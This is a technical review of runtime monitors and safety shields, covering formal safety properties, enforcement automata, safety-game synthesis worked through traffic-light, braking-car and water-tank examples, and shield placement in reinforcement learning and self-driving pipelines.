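# Runtime monitors and shields in reactive synthesis, safe reinforcement learning and autonomous driving

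## What runtime monitors and shields are, and where they sit

A shield checks a controller's actions while the system runs, and blocks or replaces any action that would break a stated safety rule. The controller may be a circuit, a neural network or the planning software of a car. A runtime monitor is simpler because it only observes the running system and reports whether the rule still holds. Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues proposed shields in *Shield Synthesis* (2015) for hardware designs too complex to verify in full. Researchers later attached them to programs that learn by trial and error, and self-driving cars have components that check a planned path in a similar way.

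Shields are attractive mostly because they can be small. Proving anything about a large controller is hard, but the list of things it must never do may be short enough to handle exactly. Bloem and colleagues suggest that engineers could then certify only the shield.

### The control loop

A controller works in a loop. It receives an observation of the current state and picks an action, which, together with whatever else happens in the world, produces a new state. The controller's policy is the mapping from what it has observed to what it does next.

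Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for finding a policy by trial and error. The learning program, or agent, receives a numerical reward after each action, and training adjusts the policy to increase the expected total reward. The standard model of this process is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions for each state, the probabilities of the possible next states for each state and action, and rewards for the transitions between states. The probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

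The overview article *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses a delivery drone as its example. The drone moves from cell to cell on a grid, and a south-west wind can push it off course. If it flies north from cell 4A, it reaches cell 4B with probability p and cell 5B, which is a building, with probability 1 − p. If it flies east from 4A, it ends up in a building whether or not the wind pushes it off course.

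Rewards alone do not keep the drone safe, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose p is 0.99, each move loses one point, a crash loses 100 points in total, and the route north through 4A saves five moves. The shortcut then gains 5 points but loses an expected 0.01 × 100 = 1 point to crashes, so the policy with the highest expected reward takes it and crashes on one flight in a hundred. A penalty above 500 points would make the detour the better choice, but an agent learning by plain trial and error discovers the penalty by crashing. Research on safe reinforcement learning has tried reshaping the reward, limiting a penalty tracked separately from the reward, and blocking unsafe actions as they come up, which is what shields do.

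### Safety properties and how to write them

"Never fly into a building" is a safety property, a rule that something bad never happens. What matters in the definition is when a violation shows. A run that breaks a safety property does so after finitely many steps, and nothing afterwards can repair it. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, put this in symbols. Write P(σ) for "the sequence of actions σ obeys the rule". Then P is a safety property if, for every finite sequence σ,

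¬P(σ) ⇒ ¬P(σ′) for every σ′ that extends σ.

Their example is access control: once a program has opened a forbidden resource, it has no way to "un-access" it.

"Eventually deliver the package" is a liveness property, which requires something good to happen at some point. No finite run can violate it, because the drone might still deliver on the next move. "Deliver within 30 minutes" sounds like a goal too, but it is a safety property, because it is permanently violated if the package hasn't been delivered when the 30 minutes are up.

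Schneider points out in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that forbidding extra behaviour never violates a safety property, so a mechanism could even forbid everything. For example, a drone that never takes off obeys the rule "never fly into a building". A shield must therefore do more than guarantee safety. Bloem and colleagues also require minimum interference, meaning that the shield may change the design's output only where it must, and then as little as possible.

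Most shields enforce only safety properties. In *Follow the STARs*, Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025) built a shield for learned policies that also steers a simulated robot towards places it has to keep visiting. Requirements like this, called liveness properties, are hard to enforce at run time because whether they hold depends on an infinite run, and the shield has only a finite history. Their method uses a map of which states lead to which others to work out what progress the robot still has to make.

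Engineers commonly write both sorts of rule in linear temporal logic, which adds operators about time to ordinary logic. Two of them cover much of what follows: G, read "always", and X, read "next". (F, read "eventually", is the one for liveness.) Take a crossing between a highway and a farm road, where the green light must not jump straight from one road to the other. Half of that rule is

G ( (highway green ∧ farm road red) → X ¬(highway red ∧ farm road green) ).

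Under this formula, whenever the highway has green and the farm road has red, the next step cannot have red for the highway and green for the farm road. A second formula forbids the reverse switch. A separate rule must forbid both roads having green at once, because otherwise the controller could switch from one road to the other by passing through that state.

### Reporting, intervening and proving in advance

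It is easy to confuse monitoring with enforcement, and both with verification before use.

Offline verification checks a system before it runs. Model checking, a widely used automatic method, searches all possible runs of a model of the system for one that breaks the rule. If it finds none and the model matches the real system, no runtime mechanism is needed for that rule, as Schneider observed of verified programs. Model checking gets harder as designs grow, because the number of states explodes. It is also hard to apply when a component comes from another company without its source code.

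A runtime monitor checks only the current run. *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) limits the field to detecting violations, so a monitor that finds one typically does nothing to the program. Checking a single run is also computationally much easier than model checking. For nondeterministic finite automata, a standard way of describing sets of runs, testing whether one run belongs to a set takes memory that grows only logarithmically with the size of the input. Model checking involves testing whether one set of runs contains another, which is PSPACE-complete and so among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

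However, a monitor cannot always reach a definite verdict. Leucker and Schallhart use three verdicts: true, false and inconclusive. For the formula "always not p", the verdict becomes false as soon as p occurs. Until then it stays inconclusive, however long the monitor runs, because p may occur at the next step. The monitor can therefore never return "true" for a rule of this form.

An enforcer changes what the system does. Falcone, Fernandez and Mounier (2011), in *What can you Verify and Enforce at Runtime?*, distinguish the two kinds of monitor by their output. A verification monitor turns a sequence of events into a sequence of verdicts, while an enforcement monitor turns it into another sequence of events. They acknowledge that the distinction is less clear in practice, since a monitor that triggers an error handler has already altered the run.

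A shield is an enforcer, but its designers also prove offline that the shield and any controller they plug in will together obey the rule. Unlike a mere monitor, a shield must account for the fact that the last chance to avoid a violation may come many steps before the violation itself. Designers find those last chances by solving a safety game, a two-player game in which the system tries to stay in safe states whatever the environment does.

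### Enforcers that halt, edit or wait

Enforcement at run time began in computer security. Schneider's monitors run alongside a program and terminate it when it is about to break a rule. One of Schneider's examples is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The monitor is an automaton with two states, "no file read yet" and "file read", and a file-read operation moves it from the first to the second. The "file read" state has no transition for a send operation, so if the program attempts one, the monitor terminates it.

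Halting is crude, and Schneider already found that it cannot enforce the safety property that no user waits more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. Time keeps passing after the program stops, so the user can still wait past the limit.

Ligatti and colleagues treated the monitor as an editor of the program's actions. Their truncation automata can only halt the program, much like Schneider's monitors. Suppression automata can also drop single actions, insertion automata can add actions, and edit automata can do both. For example, a policy might require a program that acquires a resource to use it before releasing it. If the program tries to release the resource unused, an insertion automaton can insert the missing use first.

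The same work shows what a monitor can enforce if it must pass on valid actions one at a time, in lockstep with the program, and has no advance information about what the program might do. Even if it can drop or insert actions, it can enforce exactly the safety properties, the same class as a monitor that can only halt the program. A controller that must act at every clock tick is in roughly that position, which is probably a good part of why shields are associated with safety properties.

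The monitors of Falcone and colleagues have a memory, so besides halting the program they can store an event or release everything they have stored. For example, if a server must grant each request before the next one arrives, the monitor holds back each request until the grant comes, then releases both together. Storing events delays them, but it lets the monitors enforce more than safety properties. They can enforce any rule for which a run that obeys it keeps returning to points where the run so far satisfies the rule.

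None of these methods suits a system that must produce an output at every step. Bloem and colleagues reject them all for their hardware setting because a shield cannot halt, cannot insert or delete time steps, and must correct a wrong output without knowing what comes next. The same objections apply on the road, where a car travelling at 30 metres per second keeps moving when its software halts. If a monitor drops a steering command, the car still needs a steering angle. If the monitor holds a command back for a tenth of a second to see how the manoeuvre turns out, the car travels three metres in that time.

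The remaining option is to substitute a different output in the same time step. Schneider treated this as a minor variation on halting, but noted that some safety properties can leave a program with no acceptable step to substitute. This is the main difficulty for a machine in motion. A shield has to keep the system out of any state in which every available action is unsafe, so it sometimes has to reject an action that looks harmless at the time.

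Pinisetty, Roop and colleagues (2016), in *Runtime enforcement of reactive systems using synchronous enforcers*, formalized the requirement that an enforcer respond immediately. Their condition, which they call instantaneity, is that the enforcer E releases one event for every event it receives, so |E(σ)| = |σ|, where σ is the input sequence and E(σ) the output sequence. The enforcer also may not take back events it has released, and it must not change an event that breaks no rule. For example, if signals B and R must never occur together and the program answers B with R, the enforcer must switch R off within the same step. Unlike Bloem and colleagues' shield, it can also edit the inputs before the program receives them.

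*Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (2026) presents a less rigid enforcer for events that carry real-valued times. The enforcer may again suppress, delay or insert events, and can add one just before a deadline if the program has produced nothing, but it must still react to each incoming event at once.

### Where the check sits in a car

Self-driving software is often a chain of parts. Perception turns data from cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner) into a list of objects with positions and speeds. Prediction estimates where other road users will go. The planner then proposes a trajectory for the ego vehicle, which is the car under control. A trajectory is a path with a speed at each point, usually covering the next few seconds. Finally, the actuators steer, accelerate or brake the car to follow the trajectory. In some newer systems, a single neural network turns sensor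 data into a trajectory.

The safety check comes between the proposal and its execution:

perception → prediction → planner → **admission layer** → actuators

The car follows the trajectory if it passes and otherwise executes a fallback, such as braking to a stop. This report uses "admission layer" for any such component, since the sources have no common name for it and use "guard", "safeguard", "safety filter" or "validation layer". It sits in the same place as a post-posed shield in reinforcement learning, which checks an action the agent has already chosen. A pre-emptive shield instead gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from.

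Schneider's monitors work only if their input corresponds to what the program really does and the program cannot tamper with them. Engineers can meet both conditions on a computer because the machine can intercept every operation. An admission layer can likewise intercept every trajectory, so the position of the earlier enforcers is easy to copy. Reliable input is harder to get, because whether a trajectory is safe also depends on where cyclists and lorries are and what they will do over the next few seconds, and the car detects them only through its sensors. If the layer takes its list of objects from the same perception software as the planner, a pedestrian missing from the planner's list is also missing from the layer's, and the layer will not reject a trajectory for endangering that pedestrian.

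## A traffic-light controller: how a shield is synthesised

Bloem and colleagues explain their method with a traffic-light controller for the crossing of a highway and a farm road. A real controller may coordinate with neighbouring lights, read car sensors and pedestrian buttons, and adjust its timing to the hour and the weather, which can make it too complex to verify. But its interface has only one input and two outputs. The input p is 1 when an emergency vehicle is approaching and 0 otherwise. The outputs h and f are the highway light and the farm-road light, written as a pair, so gr means green for the highway and red for the farm road.

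Three rules must hold whatever else the controller does:

1. The output is never gg.
2. If p = 1, the output is rr.
3. The output never changes from gr to rg, or from rg to gr, without passing through rr.

### Two rules that need only a truth table

Rules 1 and 2 each concern a single moment, so a shield can enforce them using only the current input and the controller's current output. A table lists everything the shield must do.

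| p | Controller's output | Shield's output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | rr | rr |
| 0 | rg | rg |
| 0 | gr | gr |
| 0 | gg | gr |
| 1 | anything | rr |

The shield could also correct gg to rg or rr, and gr is an arbitrary choice. With 0 for red and 1 for green, the table becomes two formulas for the corrected outputs:

h′ = ¬p ∧ h

f′ = ¬p ∧ ¬h ∧ f

The highway gets a green light if the controller asked for it and no emergency vehicle is coming. The farm road gets one under the same conditions, provided the controller did not also ask for green on the highway. Written as formulas, these two rules contain three "and" operations, and the circuit that the paper's tool produced for them has three gates and no memory.

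A shield that always outputs rr would obey both rules but stop all traffic. Two requirements, correctness and minimum interference, together exclude it. Correctness means that the controller and shield together satisfy every rule. The paper requires this for any controller, so the synthesis does not depend on the controller's internals. Minimum interference means that a measure of how far the shield's outputs differ from the controller's may never exceed a measure of how badly the controller broke the rules. If the controller can still avoid a violation, the second measure is zero and the shield must pass the output through unchanged.

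### A rule that needs memory

Rule 3 does not fit in the table because it depends on the previous output. With p = 0, the output gr is allowed if the highway already had green or both lights were red, but forbidden if the farm road had green. To keep track of the last output, Bloem and colleagues write the three rules as an automaton with three permitted states: H (the highway has green), F (the farm road has green) and B (both are red). When p = 0, the output may stay gr or become rr from H, and may stay rg or become rr from F. In both cases, rr leads to B. From B, all three legal outputs are allowed. When p = 1, only rr is allowed in any state. Every other output leads to an error state.

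In this automaton, rr is legal in every permitted state, so the shield can wait until the controller produces a forbidden output and correct it immediately. A car has no output that is legal in every state, because a moving car cannot be brought to a stop by the next step. Its shield must act earlier, and solving a safety game shows how much earlier.

### Solving a safety game

In the hardware version of a safety game, the environment first picks an input, the system responds with an output, and the two determine the next state. The system wins if the play never reaches an unsafe state. The winning region is the set of states from which the system can guarantee a win, whatever inputs the environment picks.

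The standard algorithm works backwards from the unsafe states. Call these Bad₀. Each pass then computes

Badᵢ₊₁ = Badᵢ ∪ {s : from s, the environment can force the next state into Badᵢ}.

The algorithm stops when a pass adds no states to the bad set, and every state outside that set belongs to the winning region. From a state added on pass i, the environment can force a violation within i steps, as *Synthesising Succinct Strategies in Safety Games* (2014) explains.

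The meaning of "force" depends on who moves first. If the environment moves first, it needs one input to which every response is bad. In the drone game of *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the drone chooses a direction before the wind responds, so a cell is bad if, for every direction, some gust leads to a bad cell. Cell 4A is bad for this reason, however unlikely the gust is.

To illustrate the passes, suppose a car is d cells from a wall and has speed v, a whole number from 0 to 3. In each step it changes its speed by at most 1 and then moves forward by the new speed. It crashes if d falls below 0. The wall does not move, so a state is marked bad when every speed the car could choose leads to a crash or to a state already marked bad.

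The first pass marks the states (d, v) = (0,2), (0,3) and (1,3). At (0,2), the car can slow only to 1, which takes it to d = −1. At (0,3) and (1,3), it can slow only to 2, which also takes it below d = 0.

The second pass adds (2,3), because from there the car can brake to speed 2 and reach (0,2), which is already marked, or keep speed 3 and crash immediately. The third pass adds nothing. For instance, (3,3) stays unmarked because braking leads to (1,2), then (0,1), then (0,0), where the car stops at the wall without hitting it.

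| Distance d | v = 0 | v = 1 | v = 2 | v = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | safe | safe | bad, pass 1 | bad, pass 1 |
| 1 | safe | safe | safe | bad, pass 1 |
| 2 | safe | safe | safe | bad, pass 2 |
| 3 or more | safe | safe | safe | safe |

The winning region is therefore every state with

d ≥ v(v − 1)/2.

This is a stopping distance. A car that brakes as hard as it can from speed v moves (v − 1) + (v − 2) + … + 0 = v(v − 1)/2 cells before it stops. The algorithm found these values by elimination, without being given the formula. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules, uses a safe following distance derived by hand from the same idea.

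The shield follows from the table. It permits a new speed w only if the state after the move is still in the winning region, which means d ≥ w(w + 1)/2. Speeds 1, 2 and 3 therefore need at least 1, 3 and 6 cells respectively. Suppose the car is at d = 5 with v = 2 and the controller requests speed 3. The move would leave the car two cells from the wall, so a check that looked only one step ahead would allow it. The shield blocks it because (2,3) is a bad state, from which braking cannot prevent a crash. At d = 6 the shield allows the same request.

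The algorithm can keep a count, for each state, of the choices not yet known to be bad. When a state is marked bad, the algorithm updates only the counts of states with a move into it, and any state whose count reaches zero is marked bad too. Each move is handled once, so the running time is linear in the size of the game graph. *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems* (2026) uses this kind of backward propagation and calls the linear-time result folklore. The difficulty is that the graph can be enormous.

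### What happens after a correction

At the crossing, suppose the farm road has a green light, p = 0 and the controller outputs gg. The shield can replace this with rg or rr, either of which is legal. To check the controller's next output, the shield must then assign the controller a state. If the intended output was rg, the state is F, and a gr in the next step is a second violation. If it was rr, the state is B, and gr is legal.

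A wrong guess causes needless corrections. In a 2017 journal version of the work, Bloem and colleagues compare two shields on the same faulty sequence, with only rules 1 and 3 in force.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | rr | gg | gr | gr | rr |
| Shield A | rr | rg | rr | gr | rr |
| Shield B | rr | rr | gr | gr | rr |

The controller makes one mistake, in step 2. Shield A changes that output to rg. Because gr cannot follow rg, Shield A must also override the controller's valid output of gr in step 3. Shield B changes the output in step 2 to rr and returns control to the controller immediately.

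To avoid guessing, the 2015 method tracks every possible state, which after the gg in state F means the set {F, B}. This is a subset construction, a standard technique in which each state of a new automaton stands for a set of states of the old one. If the next output is gr with p = 0, only B allows it, so the set becomes {H}. If the next output is rg with p = 1, neither F nor B allows it, and the shield records a second violation. Bloem and colleagues call this principle "innocent until proved guilty".

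The shield's own outputs need separate tracking, because rule 3 applies to what the lights actually show. If the shield has just shown rg, it cannot show gr next, even if the controller turns out not to be at fault. The choice of correction therefore matters too, because it can restrict what the shield may show next.

Bloem and colleagues express "as little as possible" as a time limit. A k-stabilising shield may differ from the controller for at most k consecutive steps, counting the step of the violation. A violation here means leaving the winning region, so the k steps start with the controller's choice that would do so, possibly well before any rule would be broken. If a second violation occurs while recovery steps remain, the shield enters a fail-safe mode, in which it still enforces the rules but no longer limits its deviation from the controller. In the basic construction it never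 leaves this mode. A 1-stabilising shield never enters fail-safe mode, because no recovery steps remain after the step of the violation.

Finding such a shield means solving a safety game. One side chooses the input and the controller's output, and the shield then chooses the corrected output. The game state combines the set of possible controller states, a counter for the recovery period, a record of whether the shield has just deviated, and the state of the rules under the shield's own outputs. A state is unsafe if the shield has broken a rule or deviated outside a recovery period. Because the opposing side can choose any controller output, a winning strategy for the shield works for every controller. The tool starts with k = 1 and raises k if no winning strategy exists.

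For some rules no k is large enough. For example, a rule may let a system commit at the start to one of two output patterns and then require that pattern forever. If the first output fits neither, the shield has to pick a pattern. The controller may then follow the other one, which the rule would equally have allowed, and the shield must overrule it for the rest of the run. The 2017 article found k-stabilising shields impossible for many safety-critical systems and proposed admissible shields for them. An admissible shield recovers in the fewest steps it can guarantee. If it cannot guarantee a number, it chooses the correction that ends soonest if the controller's later outputs are favourable.

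The fail-safe mode also drew criticism because faults often come in bursts. *Specification and Optimal Reactive Synthesis of Run-time Enforcement Shields* (Pandya and Wakankar, 2020) describes an alternative by Wu and colleagues that drops the limit k and makes the smallest possible change at every step. The paper extends this method to minimise the expected number of changes over a chosen number of future steps. This is arguably the more natural reading of minimum interference, though it no longer guarantees when control returns.

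### Sizes, times and two planted bugs

For all three traffic rules, the 2015 tool produced a 1-stabilising shield in a fraction of a second. After optimisation, the shield had 41 gates and 5 latches, which store one bit each. Most of its states were unreachable or equivalent, so its behaviour reduces to three states that match H, B and F.

The shield was attached to a textbook traffic-light controller with two planted bugs. The first made the controller jump from rg to gr in a rare situation, as the last car left the farm road. The shield showed rr for one step and then accepted gr. The second made the controller turn only the highway red when an emergency vehicle approached. The shield turned the farm road red as well.

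A second test used an arbiter for the AMBA bus, a component that decides which part of a chip may use a shared connection. One rule forbids a new access until a locked burst of four transfers has finished. A deliberate counting error made the arbiter start the next burst one transfer too early, and the shield blocked the start. The arbiter's counter then ran as though the blocked burst were under way, so the arbiter issued no new start until that burst would have finished. The rule held throughout, but the chip lost a burst. Minimum interference applies to the outputs, and a small change there can do considerable harm elsewhere in the system.

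The arbiter also served as a stress test with growing sets of rules. The table compares some of the 2015 synthesis times with those Pandya and Wakankar reported in 2020 for the same rules.

| Arbiter rules | Automaton states | Outputs | Smallest k | 2015 tool, seconds | 2020 tool, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 12 | 3 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.002 |
| 1, 2, 4 | 8 | 6 | 2 | 7.8 | 0.2 |
| 1, 3, 4 | 15 | 5 | 2 | 65 | 0.25 |
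| 1, 2, 3, 5 | 18 | 4 | 2 | 242 | 0.017 |
| 1, 2, 4, 5 | 12 | 7 | not found | over 3,600 | 1.27 |

Synthesis took more than an hour for three of the nine rule sets in the 2015 test. The first and last rows both have 12 automaton states, so the number of states alone does not explain the long times. The last row has seven outputs instead of three, and each extra output doubles the combinations that a shield could choose from. The 2020 times are for shields without a limit k, so the two columns are not directly comparable. They still suggest that much of the synthesis time in 2015 was due to the method and a prototype tool rather than the rules.

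### Why a shield can succeed where other methods fail

Verifying the traffic controller means exploring all its states, including those for the sensors, timers and links to other crossings. Synthesising the controller from scratch avoids that but requires a complete specification of its behaviour, which can be as hard to write as the controller is to build. The shield needs only three short rules and stays the same even if the controller doubles in size. The shield is also small enough for an ordinary model checker to verify, and the 2015 tool can pass its output to one.

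Synthesis time depends instead on the size of the rules. If the automaton for the combined rules has R states, the bound on synthesis time grows with 2²ᴿ, because the subset construction may need every set of states. One more state multiplies that factor by four, and R can itself grow as the product of the sizes of the individual rules. Bloem and colleagues argue that critical rules are usually few and often have a single state, like "never gg". That is reasonable for a traffic light but much less obviously true of a car, where even the toy example needed distance and speed.

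The rules must also be consistent, or no shield exists. *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields* (Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the environment sets a whole number x and the system sets a whole number y. If x is below 2, the next y must be above 1. If x is 2 or more, the current y must be below x. The two rules conflict if the environment sets x to 1 and then to 2, because in the second step y must be above 1 and below 2, which no whole number is. The paper's method searches for short sequences like this one to show engineers why the synthesis failed.

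### Rules nobody wrote

A shield enforces only the rules in its specification. At the crossing, rule 3 is satisfied if both lights are red for a single step, even when that is too short for a lorry to clear the junction. No rule covers pedestrians. A controller that shows rr all day breaks no rule, so the shield must not intervene. A shield also depends on accurate information about its surroundings, and *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* points out that it cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly.

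### Goals that must eventually be reached

The all-red controller violates an obvious goal, that each road eventually gets a green light. This is a liveness property, and it conflicts with minimum interference. The controller could always turn the light green later, so a shield that intervenes only when it must would wait forever. The 2017 article therefore requires only that the shield's corrections preserve the goal when the controller meets it on its own.

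One solution is to set a deadline, because "green within b steps" is a safety property, which the 2015 tool accepts. But a long deadline can make synthesis slow and the circuit large. For one common rule pattern, synthesis with deadlines of 12, 14 and 16 steps took 5.4, 38 and 377 seconds, and the circuit grew from 2,901 to 13,140 gates. A simpler pattern, "p happens within 256 steps", took only 33 seconds and 134 gates.

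Another approach blocks only actions that would put the goal out of reach, such as a detour that leaves a drone too little battery to arrive. This keeps the goal achievable but does not make the agent pursue it. Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025) build such shields in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*. GR(1) is a restricted form of temporal logic for specifying what a system guarantees as long as its environment meets certain assumptions. Both the guarantees and the assumptions may include conditions that must recur forever, and synthesis takes far less computation than for the full logic.

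Their main concern is what happens when an assumption fails. In one test, an agent runs a pump in a mine. The pump must run after high water and stay off after methane, and the shield assumes that the two never occur together. When they do, the rules conflict. The method detects the broken assumption, weakens the pumping rule to apply only without methane, and synthesises a new shield while the system runs. Agents with this shield met the repaired rules in every evaluation, while agents with a fixed shield enforcing both original rules never did. This comparison somewhat favours the repair, since all agents were scored against the weakened rules. In a second test, based on the submarine game Seaquest, oxygen ran out faster than assumed. The method kept the oxygen rule and dropped only the goals of reaching divers that had become impossible.

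Anand and colleagues' shield also pushes the agent towards the goal. It works on policies that choose actions at random with given probabilities. The shield sets the probability of unsafe actions to zero and counts how often the agent has missed a chance to make progress. For each missed chance, it adds a fixed amount γ to the weight of the actions that would make progress, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. Suppose a robot stays put with probability 0.9 and moves towards its charging station with probability 0.1, and γ is 0.1. After five missed chances the weights are 0.9 and 0.6, so the robot moves with probability 0.6/1.5 = 0.4. Once it moves, the count returns to zero. The shield also removes any action whose probability falls below a threshold, so the robot cannot stay put forever.

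This shield changes the behaviour of an agent that has broken no rule, which a shield in the 2015 sense is not allowed to do. Anand and colleagues allow the change but limit its size. For any fixed length of run, a small enough γ and threshold ensure that the probability of each history compatible with the goal falls by no more than a chosen amount. A smaller γ also means a longer wait for the goal. An operator can raise γ while the robot is running, for example when its battery is low.

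## A water tank and a toy car: shielding a learner before or after it chooses

The traffic-light shield corrects a finished controller. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues attached a shield to a program that was still learning, and so still trying actions to see what they do. They wanted the safety rule to hold during training as well as afterwards.

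At the crossing, the rules alone were enough to build the shield because the lights show whatever it outputs. The effect of a learner's action also depends on the environment, where water keeps draining and cars keep rolling. A learner's shield therefore also needs an abstraction, a simplified model of the environment that keeps only what matters for safety but must cover everything the real environment can do.

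At the crossing, the shield had to track several possible states after a correction because it could not determine which output the controller should have produced. With a learner, the shield only has to track the actual state, because the learner observes the result of the replaced action and chooses its next action from there.

### Building the shield for a water tank

The worked example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Water flows in at 1 to 2 litres per second, only when the inflow valve is open, and flows out at 0 to 1 litre per second whatever the controller does. A heater keeps the water warm, and nobody knows in advance how its energy use depends on the water level. The learner must find the valve settings that save energy, while the shield must keep the tank from overflowing or running dry and limit wear by holding each valve setting for at least three seconds.

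With one time step per second, the rules in temporal logic are

G (level > 0)

∧ G (level < 100)

∧ G ( (open ∧ X close) → XX close ∧ XXX close )

∧ G ( (close ∧ X open) → XX open ∧ XXX open ).

Under the third line, if the valve is open now and closed in the next second, it must stay closed for two more seconds. The fourth line is the same rule for opening.

These rules become an automaton with six working states, which record whether the valve is open or closed and whether it has been that way for one second, two, or at least three. The controller may switch the valve only after at least three seconds in its current setting. Switching earlier leads to an error state, as does any level below 1 litre or above 99, which is slightly stricter than the first two lines require.

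The abstraction has 100 states, one for each water level in litres, and specifies which levels can follow which. With the valve open, the level stays the same (1 litre in, 1 out) or rises by up to 2 litres per second (2 in, none out). With the valve closed, it falls by at most 1 litre per second. The abstraction omits the heater because its energy use doesn't affect safety.

The safety game has 602 states. Of these, 600 pair one of 6 valve histories with one of 100 water levels, one is an error state, and one represents behaviour that the abstraction rules out. In every turn, the environment picks the next observed level within the limits of the abstraction, and the system picks "open" or "close". The backward search described for the traffic light then finds the winning region.

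Most of the 602 states are winning. In one of them, the tank holds 3 litres and the valve has been open for at least three seconds. Closing the valve is legal and the tank isn't empty, but the valve must then stay closed for three seconds, during which the level could fall to 2, then 1, then 0. The level might stay at 3 if nobody draws any water, but the shield has to account for every sequence of levels that fits the abstraction, so it blocks "close". At 4 litres, the level can fall no lower than 1 litre before the valve may open again, so the shield allows "close".

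The upper limit works the same way. Once opened, the valve must stay open for three seconds, which can add up to 3 × 2 = 6 litres. The automaton permits levels up to 99 litres, so the shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93.

| Valve setting so far | Request | The shield allows it if the level is |
|---|---|---|
| open for at least 3 seconds | close | 4 or more |
| open for at least 3 seconds | stay open | 97 or less |
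| closed for at least 3 seconds | open | 93 or less |
| closed for at least 3 seconds | stay closed | 2 or more |
| changed less than 3 seconds ago | switch | never |

Alshiekh and colleagues give the limits 4 and 93. The limits 97 and 2 follow from the same arithmetic applied to a single second.

### What the guarantee rests on

An abstraction must include all behaviour that can occur in the real environment, though it may also include behaviour that never occurs. Alshiekh and colleagues express this as the condition that no sequence of states and actions possible in the real environment may take the abstraction into its error state. The abstraction can have finitely many states even if the real environment has infinitely many, and it needs no probabilities.

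Under this condition they prove two properties, the first of which is correctness. From every winning state, and for every observation that may come next, at least one action leads to another winning state. The shield therefore always has an action to offer, and the run can break a rule only after the environment has behaved in a way the abstraction does not allow.

The second is minimum interference. For every action the shield blocks, the proof constructs another environment that fits the abstraction and everything observed so far, but where the action would leave some probability of a violation whatever the learner did afterwards. The shield has to block the action because its observations don't distinguish this environment from the actual one.

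Minimum interference is therefore relative to the abstraction. Suppose the taps connected to the tank always draw at least half a litre per second. Opening the valve at 94 litres would then raise the level to at most 98.5 litres, which is safe. The shield still blocks this action because the abstraction allows an outflow of zero. An engineer who knows about the taps can tighten the abstraction and get a more permissive shield.

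An abstraction that leaves something out is more dangerous. If a faulty valve lets in 3 litres per second, opening it at 93 litres can add 9 litres and flood the room. The game counts any such departure from the abstraction as a win for the system, because the shield only has to work in environments that fit the abstraction. The system can then no longer lose, so the construction, taken literally, permits every action from then on. This is fine for the proof, but the operator of a real plant would want the opposite. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends defining a fallback, such as braking, landing or taking the safest action still available, for states outside the winning region.

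### Two places for the same check

Let g be the current state of the game, l the latest observation (here the water level) and W the winning region. Write δ(g, l, a) for the state that follows if action a is executed. A pre-emptive shield outputs a set of actions:

λ(g, l) = { a : δ(g, l, a) ∈ W }.

The agent chooses one action from this set and the environment executes it. At 95 litres, if the valve has been closed for at least three seconds, the set contains only "close". At 50 litres, it contains both "open" and "close".

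A post-posed shield receives the agent's choice as a further input and outputs a single action:

λ(g, l, a) = a, if δ(g, l, a) ∈ W

λ(g, l, a) = a′, otherwise.

Here a′ is a safe action the designer fixed in advance. At 95 litres, the shield changes the request "open" to "close". Both kinds of shield then update the game state with the action actually executed.

A valve has only two settings, so a shield has at most one possible replacement for an unsafe choice. For a robot that can move in four directions, there may be three, and the shield's fixed choice could be the worst of them for the robot's task. Alshiekh and colleagues let the agent submit a ranking (a¹, …, aᵏ) of some or all of its actions. The shield executes the first safe entry, and picks an action outside the ranking only if every entry is unsafe. If the ranking covers all actions, the robot takes its highest-ranked safe action,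 which is the same action that an agent that always takes its top choice would pick from a pre-emptive shield's list.

A post-posed shield acts after the agent has chosen an action but before that action takes effect. Later papers often shorten the names of the two placements to pre-shield and post-shield, but these terms can also refer to when the shield is added. In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023), a pre-shield operates during training, and a post-shield is one that an engineer adds afterwards. Under that usage, a shield that replaces actions throughout training is a pre-shield, even though it is post-posed. The 2018 conference abstract of *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* describes only a shield that corrects actions, while the 2017 preprint presents both placements.

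Pre-shields and post-shields treat the same actions as safe. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026), in *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, derive both from the maximally permissive winning strategy, which permits every action that keeps the system in the winning region. Their pre-shield passes on the set of permitted actions. Their post-shield keeps the proposed action if it is in that set, and otherwise offers the members of the set as replacements. They conclude that the two are the same from the point of view of synthesis. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) had already built a post-posed shield by taking one of the actions that a pre-emptive shield returns, with no further information. An engineer who has solved the game once can therefore build either type, and switching between them does not make the tank safer.

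In *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), Cano Córdoba proves that a safety game the system can win has exactly one correct pre-shield with minimal interference. The corresponding post-shields all intervene at the same moments but may substitute different actions, which leaves the designer a choice. Alshiekh and colleagues leave the substitute arbitrary. Cano Córdoba proposes choosing it by how far the resulting state is from an unsafe one, or by how much observation delay the system could then tolerate.

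### What each placement asks of the learner

A pre-emptive shield needs an agent that accepts a new list of actions at every step and chooses only from that list. Cano Córdoba calls such an agent "pre-shield-ready". Two widely used learning algorithms, proximal policy optimization and deep Q-learning, have masked versions that take the forbidden actions as an extra input, so adding the shield is simple. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* warns that adding it can be hard without a masked version. A finished policy that returns one fixed action per state can't use the list, because it has no alternative when its action is missing.

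A post-posed shield requires much less. It can sit behind a policy that has stopped learning without any change to the policy's software, which is a considerable advantage if the policy comes from another company. If the agent is still learning, its training program must also receive the action that was executed. Otherwise it would credit the reward to the wrong action.

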